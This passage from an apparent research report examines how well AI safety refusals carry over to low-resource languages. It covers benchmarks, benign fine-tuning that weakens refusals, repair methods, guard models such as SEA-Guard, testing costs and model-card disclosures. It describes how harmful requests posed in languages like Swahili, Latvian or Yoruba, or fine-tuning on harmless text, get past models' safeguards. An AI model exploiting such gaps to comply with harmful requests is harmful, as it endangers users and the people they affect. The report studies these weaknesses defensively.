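For Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the retained share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at about 27%. Qwen2.5 retained about 1% in Hausa, and both Qwen2.5 and Mistral had negative shares in Swahili. The locally rewritten questions gave similar results, so unfamiliar cultural references were not the main reason for the loss.

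Native speakers also read the replies and found repetition, unexpected changes of language and garbled text, especially in Twi and Amharic. But in one case Mistral answered a harmful request in fluent Swahili. This suggests that it could process the language well enough and still failed to refuse, which fits Aziz and colleagues' account.

The two studies' findings on the activations themselves are harder to reconcile. A retained share of 5% is compatible with good separation, because a weak signal can still separate harmful from harmless requests, as in the Khmer example. A negative share is incompatible with good separation, because it means that harmful questions score lower on average than safe ones. Oppong and colleagues defined the direction from English alone, while Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages and chose, for each model, the layer with the strongest effect on refusals. The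 teams also used different questions. Any of these choices could explain the disagreement.

Oppong and colleagues call their evidence correlational. They also note that developers do not explicitly train models of this size for safety in African languages, so they had no well-trained African language for comparison. Their results show how little English training carries over to these languages, but not how well the models would do if a developer included these languages in safety training.

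### What fine-tuning does to refusals

Even if a developer releases a model that reliably refuses harmful requests in Korean, someone else can weaken those refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless Korean text. Shin and Hwang trained copies of their two models on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions and replies in one language, with no added safety examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew an unsafe reply before and after this training, as judged by the model Gemma 3.

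| Language | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after | Qwen3 8B before | Qwen3 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 37.8 | 57.9 | 10.7 | 44.6 |
| Bengali | 42.8 | 50.0 | 32.0 | 36.8 |
| Swahili | 55.9 | 58.5 | 72.9 | 73.4 |
| Telugu | 47.4 | 49.3 | 50.0 | 52.8 |
| Average | 46.0 | 53.9 | 41.4 | 51.9 |

Korean accounts for most of the average increase. Qwen3 had been fairly safe in Korean and lost much of that safety, whereas it had little safety to lose in Swahili. An investigator would therefore have reason to look first at the developer's work if the adapted Swahili model were unsafe, and at the fine-tuner's if the adapted Korean model were.

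The effect also depends on the model and the test language. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned more than 350 versions of small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters), each on 1,000 harmless examples in one of nine languages. They then sent each version 440 harmful requests in English and in the language used to fine-tune it.

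After training on harmless Portuguese text, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 complied with 72.0% of harmful requests in English, up from 30.2%, and 60.3% in Portuguese, up from 17.7%. The smallest Qwen3 model generally complied with fewer harmful requests, but it also answered fewer ordinary ones, so it had probably become a worse model overall. These results come from training settings that change a model quickly. With gentler settings, the small Gemma's compliance with harmful requests in Portuguese still rose to 42.5%.

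After Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in Portuguese, it complied with about four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Yet when they fine-tuned it in languages other than English, its compliance with harmful requests in English generally fell. This is the most worrying result for a charity that adapts a model, because a charity that tested only in English could conclude that the model had become safer. Accuracy tests would not have been a reliable warning either, because changes in general ability did not consistently match changes in safety.

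Fine-tuned models published online show a similarly mixed pattern. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compares public fine-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen with the originals on four measures, including safety and excessive refusal. Most versions did worse overall, but the largest average loss across both families was in general ability. On excessive refusal, the Llama versions scored slightly better but the Qwen versions scored about 20 points worse, so fine-tuning can make a model too cautious as well as too compliant.

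Damage can accumulate when several organisations adapt a model in turn. *SafeAnchor* (2026) trained Llama-2-7B successively on medicine, law, computer code, finance and science. The model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after the first round and to 24.9 after the fifth. Mixing safety examples into each round kept the final score at 50.9, and the paper's own method kept it at 81.6. Llama-2 is an old model, and the rounds covered different subjects rather than different languages. But no single fine-tuner in such a chain would have caused most of the loss, so it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

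The developer's choice of safety training also affects how much of it survives fine-tuning. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares two ways of choosing the replies a model learns to give to harmful requests. One version of Llama-3-8B learned a fixed refusal, and the other learned replies designed to survive further training. Fine-tuning both on 7,473 harmless maths problems lowered the first version's refusal rate from 60.6% to 16.2% and the second's from 67.7% to 34.2%.

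### Repairs that change the model

Developers can add languages to their safety training before release. This normally requires suitable replies in each language, which are expensive to produce. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, avoid that expense with a consistency loss, a number that grows when translations of the same request produce activations that point in different directions. Training the model to reduce this number makes those directions more similar, and it requires translated requests but no replies in the target languages. Bu and colleagues report better safety across languages with little effect on the models' other abilities.

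Someone must still translate the requests, and the method can only spread safety behaviour that already exists in some language. If a request concerns a harm that the English examples do not cover, making the Swahili and English activations match will not produce a refusal.

Other methods change a small part of a finished model. Since the weights are public, a fine-tuner could use them as well as a developer. Liang and colleagues edit only the units that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. They choose a change in the weights, Δ, that makes this sum as small as possible:

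‖XΔ − D‖² + γ‖NΔ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

X contains activations from harmful requests in the target languages, and D is the difference between the selected units' responses to those requests and their responses in English. The first term rewards closing that difference. N contains activations from harmless requests, and the second term penalises changes that would affect them. The third term keeps the edit small, and γ and λ weight the last two terms. A computer can solve this directly, without a training run.

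On 313 harmful requests per language, the edit reduced Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe replies from 39 to 9 in Japanese and from 98 to 60 in Bengali. MPO, a training method meant to make a model favour safe replies as strongly in other languages as in English, reduced the Bengali figure to 25 on its own and to 11 when combined with the edit. But for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the edit alone increased unsafe replies in Hebrew from 39 to 46.

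Those tests used machine translation and an automated judge, and they covered no African languages. Liang and colleagues also tested school maths and general knowledge. Performance changed little for most models, but these tests could not show whether a model had started to refuse harmless requests. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) takes a related approach and focuses training on the parts of a model that support safety in several languages. This gave a lower average rate of harmful replies than the alternatives on both models tested.

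*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) describes a method called Soteria that updates about 3% of a model's parameters. For each language, it adjusts only the attention heads (components that relate different parts of a text to one another) most responsible for harmful replies. Safety improved in all ten languages tested, including Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, and general ability held up. Updating so few parameters reduces the computing needed, but finding the right heads still requires examples in each language.

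A fine-tuner with no safety examples in its own language can use English ones. Shin and Hwang combined parts of a model trained on the local language with parts of a copy trained on their 2,000 English safety examples. Llama's average share of unsafe replies was 46.0% originally, 53.9% after language training and 31.4% after the two models were combined. For Qwen3, combining them reduced the share from 51.9% to 38.1%. Adding the English safety examples to the language training was less effective, with shares of 38.7% for Llama and 42.7% for Qwen3. Neither approach helped Qwen3 in Swahili, where about 73–74% of replies remained unsafe.

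More data in the target language does not always produce better results. *AI Safety Lost in Translation* (Wu and Brandao, 2026) tested remedies for small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models in English and Italian. Fine-tuning on safety examples in both languages repeatedly did worse than other remedies. Fine-tuning in English alone sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian and made some models worse. Changing the model's instructions generally worked, and a deployer can do that without altering the weights. Italian is a high-resource language, so a shortage of Italian text is unlikely to explain these failures.

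Poor training examples can make models less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an attempt to teach open-weight models to refuse by training them on replies from OpenAI's o1-mini, some of which neither clearly refused nor clearly answered. Training on the unfiltered replies raised the success rate of attempts to get past the safeguards by up to 16.6 percentage points. Filtering out the ambiguous replies reduced the damage. In a Hindi project, 40,000 carefully selected examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

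Safety training in one language can sometimes make a model safer in neighbouring languages. *IndoSafety* (2025) reports that training the South-East Asian model Sailor2 on safety examples in formal Indonesian also made it safer in Javanese and Sundanese. But Banerjee and colleagues cite experiments in which factual corrections made in English often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. A developer that fixes a dangerous medical error in English would therefore need to test the same question in other languages before calling the problem solved.

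### Guard models

Fine-tuning the main model cannot weaken a separate guard model, so a guard is useful protection for deployers who know little about a model's history. But the deployer has to run a second model, and the guard must itself work in the users' language.

Lemofouet and colleagues review several guards made for this purpose. SEALGuard, trained on local and translated requests in nine languages used in South-East Asia, blocked harmful requests 48% more successfully than the widely used LlamaGuard. CultureGuard was trained on 386,000 examples that native speakers helped to check. The examples covered nine languages, but the guard also worked in some others. ConsistentGuard outperformed larger classifiers after training on only 1,000 examples, which included reasoning as well as labels.

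LionGuard 2, a safety filter for Singapore, outperformed commercial filters after training on local harms and on Singlish, the local form of English. Adding carelessly translated examples made it worse. For most low-resource languages, another team got better results by translating messages into English and using an English toxicity filter than by using a multilingual one. That is a cheap option for a Swahili-speaking clinic, but translation can remove the detail that makes a message dangerous.

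### The cost of testing

Any of these repairs can fail in a particular language, so the cost of repair includes testing whether it worked. The number of requests a tester needs depends mainly on the size of the gap they want to detect.

Suppose a model declines 88% of harmful requests in English, close to the high-resource average in the MBZUAI study, and a tester wants to know whether the rate is as low as 78% in another language. Two conventional settings determine how certain the answer will be. At 5% significance, the test will report a gap in about one case in 20 when none exists. At 80% power, it will detect a real ten-point gap four times out of five. For two separate samples of equal size, the number of requests needed in each language is approximately:

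n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.1056 + 0.1716) / 0.01, or about 217 replies per language. Testing 100 languages, including English, would require about 21,700 judged replies per model. Detecting a smaller gap would require many more replies, and a larger gap far fewer.

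| Refusal rate in English | Refusal rate in the other language | Requests per language | Replies for 100 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 44% | about 14 | about 1,400 |
| 88% | 78% | about 217 | about 21,700 |
| 88% | 83% | about 774 | about 77,400 |

The formula is rough for samples as small as 14, and 14 requests would cover very few kinds of harm. Still, the largest gaps take little testing to find. A charity could discover in an afternoon that its model rarely refuses harmful requests in Swahili. It would need the larger samples only to measure a smaller gap or confirm that a repair had closed one.

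A full programme would need more than 21,700 replies. With 99 comparisons against English, a 5% error rate would produce about five false alarms even if there were no gaps. Dividing the 5% among the comparisons solves this but raises the requirement to about 517 requests per language, or 51,700 in total. Testing harmless requests as well could double that number, but using translations of the same requests in every language usually makes comparisons more precise and so reduces it.

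Tests on this scale already exist. *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer*, published by MultiLingual, reports that Welo Data tested ten models in 79 languages, with 210,000 combinations of model and request in total. That is about 266 requests per model in each language, slightly more than the 217 in the calculation.

A developer can spread much of the cost across languages by writing the English requests and testing software once, then reusing them for every language and every new model. Generating 21,700 short replies takes little computing power compared with training a model, and an automated judge can score them cheaply. Several developers could also share a test set and split the cost of making it.

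Human checking does not become cheaper in the same way, because a fluent Swahili speaker cannot check Khmer. The reading time is manageable: at one minute per reply, one annotator would need about three and a half hours for 217 replies, and 100 languages would take about 360 hours. But the developer would have to find, train and pay suitable people in every language who are willing to read harmful material, preferably at least two per language so that they could check each other's judgments.

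For widely spoken languages, a developer can hire professionals to check translations. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how professionals proofread the machine translations twice for XSafety, a test set of 2,800 requests in ten major languages, including Spanish, Hindi and Japanese. In a random sample of a tenth of the results, more than 99% passed inspection.

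In smaller languages, translation is worse and qualified people are harder to find. Native speakers checked Hawkins and colleagues' machine-translated training examples and found 17% of the Irish ones inaccurate, compared with no more than 2% in any other language. Oppong and colleagues relied on co-authors who were native speakers to correct and rewrite the questions.

Automated judges are not yet a dependable substitute for people who read the language. Shin and Hwang used two to score their results. For the original Llama in Swahili, one classed 55.9% of replies as unsafe and the other only 14.7%. For Qwen3, the figures were 72.9% and 27.2%. Without someone who reads Swahili, a developer could not tell whether Llama was failing on most harmful requests or on about one in seven.

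## Who does alignment work for regional languages

A developer with nobody on staff who reads Burmese or Latvian depends on other people to find and fix safety failures in those languages. They work in government programmes, universities and companies that serve one country, and some work alone. Most start from a large developer's open-weight model. They are a small part of the field. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English.

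### SEA-LION, a state-funded model family

AI Singapore, a government-funded research programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of open-weight models for South-East Asia. The model card for a recent version, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* (May 2026), lists about 40 team members. Singapore's National Research Foundation pays for the work, with support from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme* also invites companies to pool data and expertise and build early applications.

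The team started with Qwen3.6-27B and kept its tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces. It then used distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the predictions of a larger one, in this case a model with 397 billion parameters. The training covered Burmese, Indonesian, Filipino, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Both models and the tokenizer came from the Chinese company Alibaba, while AI Singapore supplied the regional instructions and the linguists.

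The team built earlier versions on other base models. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes how the team built version 4 on Gemma 3, after an earlier version on Gemma 2, and trained it with a Google Cloud service. Ho (2026), in *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market*, reports a switch from Llama to Qwen and presents Singapore as a testing ground for American and Chinese business models. Each new base model comes with different safety training, so a regional team has to repeat its safety tests after every switch.

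AI Singapore states on the card that "the model has not been aligned for safety." It tells developers and users to do their own safety fine-tuning, disclaims liability, and says it did not test the model against adversarial prompts. The tests on the card cover translation, reasoning, cultural knowledge, following instructions and toxicity detection. The toxicity test measures whether a model can recognise toxic text, not whether it declines to write any. Some of Alibaba's safety training may have survived the distillation, but a clinic that downloaded the model could not tell from the card how much.

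GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* reports a more optimistic view from the team, that fluency in regional languages helps a model recognise harmful requests that a model with English safety training would miss. That is plausible, but fluency alone does not guarantee it. Qwen3 became much less safe in Korean after Shin and Hwang trained it on ordinary Korean text.

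Private companies do similar work. In October 2026, GoTo, the Indonesian group that owns the ride-hailing app Gojek, released a model for Indonesian and four regional languages, as Yeo (2026) reports in *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public*. Anyone can download it for free and use it commercially. A company with millions of Indonesian customers has business reasons to pay for such a model, but those reasons would not apply to a language whose speakers are few or poor.

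### SEA-Guard, a separate safety model

AI Singapore has put its safety work mainly into a separate set of guard models. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2026) describes versions with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters for English and the same seven regional languages. The researchers work at AI Singapore, Google and VISTEC, a Thai research institute. They built the two smaller guards on SEA-LION models derived from Qwen and the largest on Gemma 3. They chose not to start from existing guard models because the developers' safety policies were opaque and might have introduced unknown biases.

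Language models wrote nearly all the training data. For each example, the team specified a country, a topic such as food or politics, and the age and sex of a fictional author. A SEA-LION model then wrote a request, and four models, including Llama and gpt-oss-20b, wrote replies. The country matters because advice that suits one country can be wrong in another, even for a shared festival. During Songkran, the Buddhist bathing ritual comes at the beginning in Myanmar but at the end in Thailand.

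Another model judged each example ten times on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and the average determined the label. An average above 0.66 meant "harmful", and one between 0.33 and 0.66 meant "sensitive". This produced 870,000 examples per language after filtering.

The team then paid 32 native speakers $18 an hour to check 100 examples each. They rated 79.5% as good and 12.3% as awkwardly written but correctly labelled. The remaining 8.2% were poor in both writing and labelling. Most of these were in Burmese, where the generating model had sometimes mixed in Thai and English. Only the project's four Burmese readers could have found this problem.

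In the hardest test, the guards judged requests for content about things people should not do in a particular country. Native speakers had labelled the requests, and translators had put the English originals into the local language. The table shows how well the 12-billion-parameter guard ranked harmful requests above others, with 100 as a perfect score. The last column gives the share of harmless requests it flagged as harmful.

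| Country and language | Score in English | Score in local language | Wrongly flagged in local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia (Indonesian) | 79.6 | 71.0 | 52.8% |
| Malaysia (Malay) | 56.9 | 51.1 | 58.8% |
| Myanmar (Burmese) | 18.7 | 24.3 | 46.9% |
| Philippines (Tagalog) | 75.3 | 73.0 | 43.8% |
| Singapore (Tamil) | 52.2 | 49.3 | 59.0% |
| Thailand (Thai) | 71.3 | 79.6 | 37.4% |
| Vietnam (Vietnamese) | 68.1 | 68.4 | 46.2% |
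| Average | 60.3 | 59.5 | 49.3% |

SEA-Guard almost closed the gap between English and the regional languages. On the same requests, Meta's 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard-3 averaged 56.7 in English and 45.1 in the local languages. But SEA-Guard flagged about half of the requests it should have let through, compared with 16.4% for LlamaGuard-3. Many of these requests were borderline, because the test counts "sensitive" requests as safe. On plainer requests that native speakers wrote, SEA-Guard scored 99 or above, and in English it wrongly flagged only 1%. A deployer could make the guard less strict, but it might then miss more harmful requests.

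Myanmar's low scores mostly reflect how few harmful requests its test set contained. The published error rates imply that only 8 of the 215 requests counted as harmful. SEA-Guard flagged all eight in Burmese, along with 97 others. This kind of score falls when harmful cases are rare, so it cannot be used to rank countries whose test sets contain different proportions of them.

### Translated and locally written tests

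Those requests come from *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that an overlapping team published earlier. It has three parts. For the general part, the team translated 600 examples from English safety sets with Google's software, and native speakers corrected the results. For the second, native speakers chose local topics and wrote safe and unsafe requests about them. The third contains the requests about forbidden or discouraged behaviour, with replies from GPT-4o.

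Because every item also exists in English, the benchmark can separate the effect of language from the effect of local knowledge. LlamaGuard-3 scored 92.1 in English and 86.8 in the regional languages on replies in the general part, but 67.1 and 64.8 on replies about locally unacceptable behaviour. Changing the subject therefore lowered its English score by about 25 points, far more than changing the language did. Some of that loss comes from borderline replies, which the benchmark counts as harmful, but GPT-4o showed the same pattern when used as a guard. A developer that tests only with translations of its English tests could miss this weakness, even if the translations are perfect.

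A test is not harder just because local people wrote it. The guards did very well on requests that native speakers wrote freely, often better than on translated ones. They struggled when recognizing a harmful reply required knowledge of the country's customs or laws.

Insulting the Thai royal family, for example, is illegal in Thailand, so a model that drafts such an insult for a Thai user could expose that person to prosecution. Yet there would be no reason for a test set translated from American English to include the request. A model should not simply refuse everything on the subject, because criticism of the royal family is legal. A distant developer would probably not know about this distinction between insult and criticism. The benchmark's Thai annotators disagreed about whether such criticism was safe, and the team used the label "sensitive" where the four annotators reached no clear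 majority.

Other locally written sets come from much smaller teams. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026), by researchers at Northwestern University in Qatar, contains 2,951 short requests in Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers. Its 11 categories include violence and radicalisation, but also family abuse, pressure at school and dangerous self-medication, and many requests take the point of view of a young or vulnerable person. A health charity would find these more useful than a set about weapons. However, all the requests are in Standard Albanian, and Zaghouani and colleagues warn that harmful slang often appears in dialect. Lemofouet and colleagues list IndoSafety among the sets that do cover regional language varieties.

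In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) worked alone on a test for four West African languages and wrote each request directly in the language being tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed Google model, declined about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. The four languages rank in the same order by how much text they have online.

The exact figures are weak. With only 14 requests per language, a single reply moves a rate by seven percentage points. The English requests were also worded differently from the others, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of language. The scoring program looked for English refusal phrases, so it could have counted a refusal in Yoruba as compliance, and it treated very short replies as refusals whatever they contained. Faruna defines the summary measure as 1 − (refusal rate in the language ÷ refusal rate in English), which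 gives 0.61 for Igala, but the published value of 0.55 is the plain difference between the two rates. Faruna acknowledges most of these limits and asks for native speakers to review the requests. The study is still one of very few safety tests that include Igala, a language with about 2 million speakers.

RefusEU is a regional dataset, but language models wrote its harmful requests, not local people. Krasnodębska and colleagues at NASK, a Polish state research institute, and University College London translated Polish instructions and examples into 11 other European languages. Language models used these to generate requests in 14 standard categories of crime, and guard models filtered the results. The test set has 1,400 requests per language, which makes it much better than LSR for comparing languages. The table shows the percentage of requests that drew a harmful reply from each of two sizes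 of Llama 3.1, according to automated judges.

| Language | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.60 | 3.29 |
| German | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Polish | 2.25 | 3.29 |
| Slovak | 12.15 | 2.43 |
| Czech | 12.95 | 2.79 |
| Lithuanian | 15.40 | 4.93 |
| Slovenian | 33.65 | 7.43 |
| Latvian | 34.55 | 5.64 |

The smaller model, the one a charity could afford to run, gave harmful replies to about a third of requests in two official languages of the European Union. Translated or generated tests can therefore expose large failures on ordinary crimes, but they cannot show how a model handles a local taboo or a dangerous local remedy, such as the toxic products that gpt-oss-20b recommended in Hausa.

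RefusEU also includes training examples that other teams can reuse. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained versions of Llama with no working refusals on examples in English alone or in all 12 languages. In the six languages with less text, the multilingual examples reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's harmful replies to 0.8%, compared with 9.1% for English alone. But the smaller model did slightly better with English alone (3.3% against 6.0%), so a regional team cannot assume that examples in its own language will always work better.

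### Microsoft's method for adding a language

Most languages have no equivalent of AI Singapore. *BYOL* ("Bring Your Own Language"), by Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft's AI for Good lab, proposes a procedure that could be repeated for many of them. The researchers sort languages by the amount of usable text online. If a language has between 5 million and 2 billion words, they add it to an existing model. If it has fewer, they put a translation system in front of a model that works in English.

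They tried the first route with Māori and Chichewa, which is widely spoken in Malawi. After comparing three open-weight models, they chose Google's Gemma 3 and trained it further on equal parts real text in the language, text machine-translated from English, and English text. They used another model to tidy the text and remove toxic material. Next they trained it on questions and answers, many also translated. The resulting 4-billion-parameter Chichewa model slightly outperformed the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on tests in Chichewa.

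This training started from the plain pretrained version of Gemma, before Google had taught it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Zamir and colleagues therefore merged the result with Google's finished version. For every weight in the model, they calculated:

M = G_pre + α(G_fin − G_pre) + β(E − G_pre)

G_pre is the weight in the pretrained Gemma, G_fin is the same weight in Google's finished version, and E is the same weight in the new Chichewa model. The first bracket is the change from Google's later training, including safety training, and the second is the change from the Chichewa training. For Chichewa, α was 0.4 and β was 0.6. If a weight is 1.0 in the pretrained model, 2.0 in the finished one and 0.5 in the Chichewa one, the merged weight is 1.0 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 1.1.

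The merged model thus receives only 40% of the change that Google's later training made to each weight. Behaviour doesn't change in strict proportion to the weights, so only tests can show how much safety remains. On ToxiGen, an English toxicity test on which higher is better, the original 4-billion-parameter Gemma scored 81.5, the unmerged Chichewa model 42.5 and the merged one 77.6. The Māori model recovered similarly. On a test of how often models produce toxic text, the merged Chichewa model did much better than the unmerged one but still scored worse than the original, with 1.44 to the original's 0.35.

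All three safety and bias tests were in English, so none measured whether the models declined harmful requests in Chichewa or Māori. Zamir and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that merging is "unlikely to guarantee robust multilingual safety on its own". They call for safety data from the communities themselves and for guard models for single languages or small language families. A charity that followed their recipe for its own language would have a more fluent model but no evidence about its safety in that language.

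Inuktitut has too little text for direct training, so Zamir and colleagues built a translation system with help from the Government of Nunavut in Canada. Translating multiple-choice questions into English before giving them to GPT-4o raised its accuracy by 14.6 percentage points. This approach may also be safer, because most of the model's safety training is in English. But a mistranslated dose or symptom would change the question the model receives, and the team did not test the approach for safety.

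### What regional teams can and cannot do

Regional teams are better placed to decide what counts as harm, write requests as people would phrase them, and notice when an automated system has produced nonsense. This work requires a modest number of paid native speakers but no access to the developer's files. The SEA-Guard results suggest that a team with enough native speakers can nearly close a language gap in a guard model.

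Regional teams depend on the developer first for the model's weights. Zamir and colleagues consider training a model from scratch infeasible for a low-resource language. Their merging formula works only if the developer has published both the pretrained and the finished version, because a regional team cannot separate the safety training from the rest using the finished version alone. AI Singapore also depended on a developer's weights, since it needed a much larger Qwen model as a teacher.

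Regional teams also lack the developer's knowledge of which requests a model was trained to refuse, in which languages and under what policy. SEA-Guard could not find this out even for published guard models. RefusEU had to generate thousands of refusals in each language, although Meta must already have had a large collection for Llama. If developers shared their refusal examples, regional teams could spend their time on translation and on harms the developers had overlooked.

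Large companies can contribute to regional safety work without running it. Google employees helped to create SEA-Guard, and Microsoft paid for the work on Chichewa. But each contribution depended on a particular partnership, and neither company had to take part.

### Languages without a team

SEA-Guard does not cover Khmer or Lao, the national languages of Cambodia and Laos, or more than 700 other languages and dialects in the region. Tasawong and colleagues say this is because no safety benchmark exists for these languages, and that they could easily extend the guard if one did. Aziz and colleagues found that small open-weight models often failed to refuse harmful requests in some languages, including Khmer.

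African languages have even fewer resources. Lemofouet and colleagues name only three benchmarks in their section on African safety tests: LSR, a policy-based set called UbuntuGuard, and Uhura, which mainly tests truthfulness. They also find that researchers have seldom validated repair methods in African languages.

Even some languages with millions of speakers have very little digital text for a team to start from. Zamir and colleagues cite Saraiki, spoken mainly in Pakistan, and Kituba, spoken in central Africa. They estimate that fewer than 100 languages have enough text to have much influence on the training of modern models. Many of the others are mainly spoken, so a team would need recordings and speech recognition before it could run any of these tests.

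## What model cards and licences promise about languages

A charity that works in a language without a regional team must rely mostly on what the developer has published about its model, usually a model card and a licence. Many developers advertise a large number of languages in the card, but "over 140 languages" may mean only that the training data included some text in each. The charity cannot tell from this figure whether the model refuses dangerous requests in those languages.

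### Four claims about a language

A developer can make four different claims about a language such as Swahili. It can say that it trained the model on Swahili, which means that the training data included some Swahili text, perhaps very little. It can say that the model is capable in Swahili, and support this with test scores. It can call Swahili a supported language, meaning that it intends people to use the model in Swahili. Or it can say that it safety-tested the model in Swahili, by sending it harmful and harmless requests in that language and recording the model's responses.

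Only the last of the four claims implies that anyone tested the model's safety in a language, and the model may have failed that test.

A model can be capable even in a language it has hardly seen in training. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), from Google DeepMind, includes a test of translation into Kalamang, an Indonesian language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model has to work from half of a grammar book included in the prompt. On a scale of 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a reference, the largest Gemma 4 model scored 52.9 and the smallest scored 15.4. A deployer could therefore give a large model a working knowledge of a language that its developer never considered.

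### What a model card is for

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to state what a model was for, which uses were out of scope, and how well it worked for different groups of people, because a model with a good average can still fail one group badly. Speakers of different languages are obvious examples of such groups, so a developer that followed the proposal closely would report results separately for each language.

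Most model cards are pages on Hugging Face, which suggests headings but leaves the contents to whoever uploads the model. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 of these cards in 2024 and found that authors filled in the sections on limitations and evaluation much less often than the section on training. Nobody appears to have counted how many cards report safety results by language.

### Google's 140 languages

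Google advertises "multilingual support in over 140 languages" in its 2025 card for the Gemma 3 models (*gemma-3-270m*). At the end of the safety results, Google adds that its evaluations "included only English language prompts".

The card also describes how Google decides whether to release a model. A group outside the development team runs its own safety evaluations with prompts that the team never sees, and the results go to the company's Responsibility & Safety Council. If these evaluations were also limited to English, the council approved a model for more than 140 languages with safety results only in English.

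The card's capability scores don't support the number of languages it claims very well either. On Global-MMLU-Lite, a multiple-choice knowledge test in several languages, the 27-billion-parameter model averaged 75.1%. The 1-billion-parameter model averaged 34.2%, compared with about 25% for guessing among four answers. Google published no multilingual scores for the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters.

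Google DeepMind's card for the next generation, *Gemma 4 31B*, does not include the admission about English prompts. This version of the card dates from July 2026 or later, because it cites that month's technical report. In the card, Google DeepMind reports "minimal policy violations" and major improvements over earlier Gemma models, but gives no safety figures and does not say which languages it tested. The technical report is no more specific.

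Google may have started testing Gemma in other languages, or it may have stopped disclosing that it doesn't. There is some reason to hope for the first, since Google DeepMind writes that Gemma 4 went through the same safety evaluations as its closed Gemini models, and Google's cards for recent Gemini models list an automated safety test in several languages. But a charity cannot tell from the Gemma 4 card whether anyone tested the model in Swahili or, if they did, what the results were. The older card was more useful to the charity because it made clear that Google had not reported any testing in Swahili.

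The Gemma 4 card also uses the word "support" for two different numbers. Its introduction mentions support for over 140 languages, while a later feature list has "support for 35+ languages, pre-trained on 140+ languages". The later wording is better because it separates training from support. But the card does not name the supported languages, so the charity cannot check whether Swahili is one of them.

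The technical report shows that Google can publish results by language. It gives speech recognition error rates for 12 languages and separate scores for speech translation into English from seven. The second-smallest model scored 49.4 when translating from Russian and 21.9 from Chinese. The card has a footnote about the omission of Chinese from one set of speech averages, but no such footnote for the safety tests.

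Both Gemma cards encourage developers to add safeguards suited to their own products. Google uses "developers" to mean the people who fine-tune or deploy Gemma. Google DeepMind also commits in the technical report to monitoring how people use the model, although it cannot see what happens on a private server.

### OpenAI's scores for 14 languages

OpenAI gives more detail about capability. Its *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the training dataset as "mostly English". The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, published on 5 August 2025, gives results for each of 14 other languages on MMMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge. Professional translators translated the test into each language. OpenAI ran the models at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

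| Language | gpt-oss-20b, low effort | gpt-oss-20b, high effort | gpt-oss-120b, low effort | gpt-oss-120b, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 81.2 | 80.6 | 85.9 |
| Bengali | 68.3 | 77.1 | 71.5 | 80.9 |
| Swahili | 46.2 | 60.7 | 59.9 | 72.3 |
| Yoruba | 38.4 | 50.1 | 49.7 | 62.4 |
| Average of 14 | 67.0 | 75.7 | 74.1 | 81.3 |

A clinic could learn from these figures that the smaller model is much weaker in Swahili than in Spanish, and that the gap grows from about 21 points to 29 if the clinic chooses low effort to save time and money. An average would have hidden these differences. One of the small Gemma 4 models averaged 76.6% on the same test, almost the same as gpt-oss-20b, but Google DeepMind published only the average, so readers of the card can't tell whether the model's Yoruba score is also near 50%.

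A multiple-choice score doesn't show how well a model writes. The larger GPT-OSS model scored about 83% on such a test in both Japanese and German. Slator's *Why OpenAI’s Open-Weight GPT-OSS Is Getting the Language Industry’s Attention* reports that some early users praised the model's translations, while others complained of questionable Japanese and of German with grammar and spelling mistakes.

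OpenAI breaks down its safety results by type of harm, not by language. NVIDIA's page for the models reproduces some of these results, listing scores of 0.996 out of 1 for both models on hateful content, and 0.995 and 0.984 on self-harm. These scores don't show how the models behave in Yoruba, though a reader could easily take them as applying to all 14 languages.

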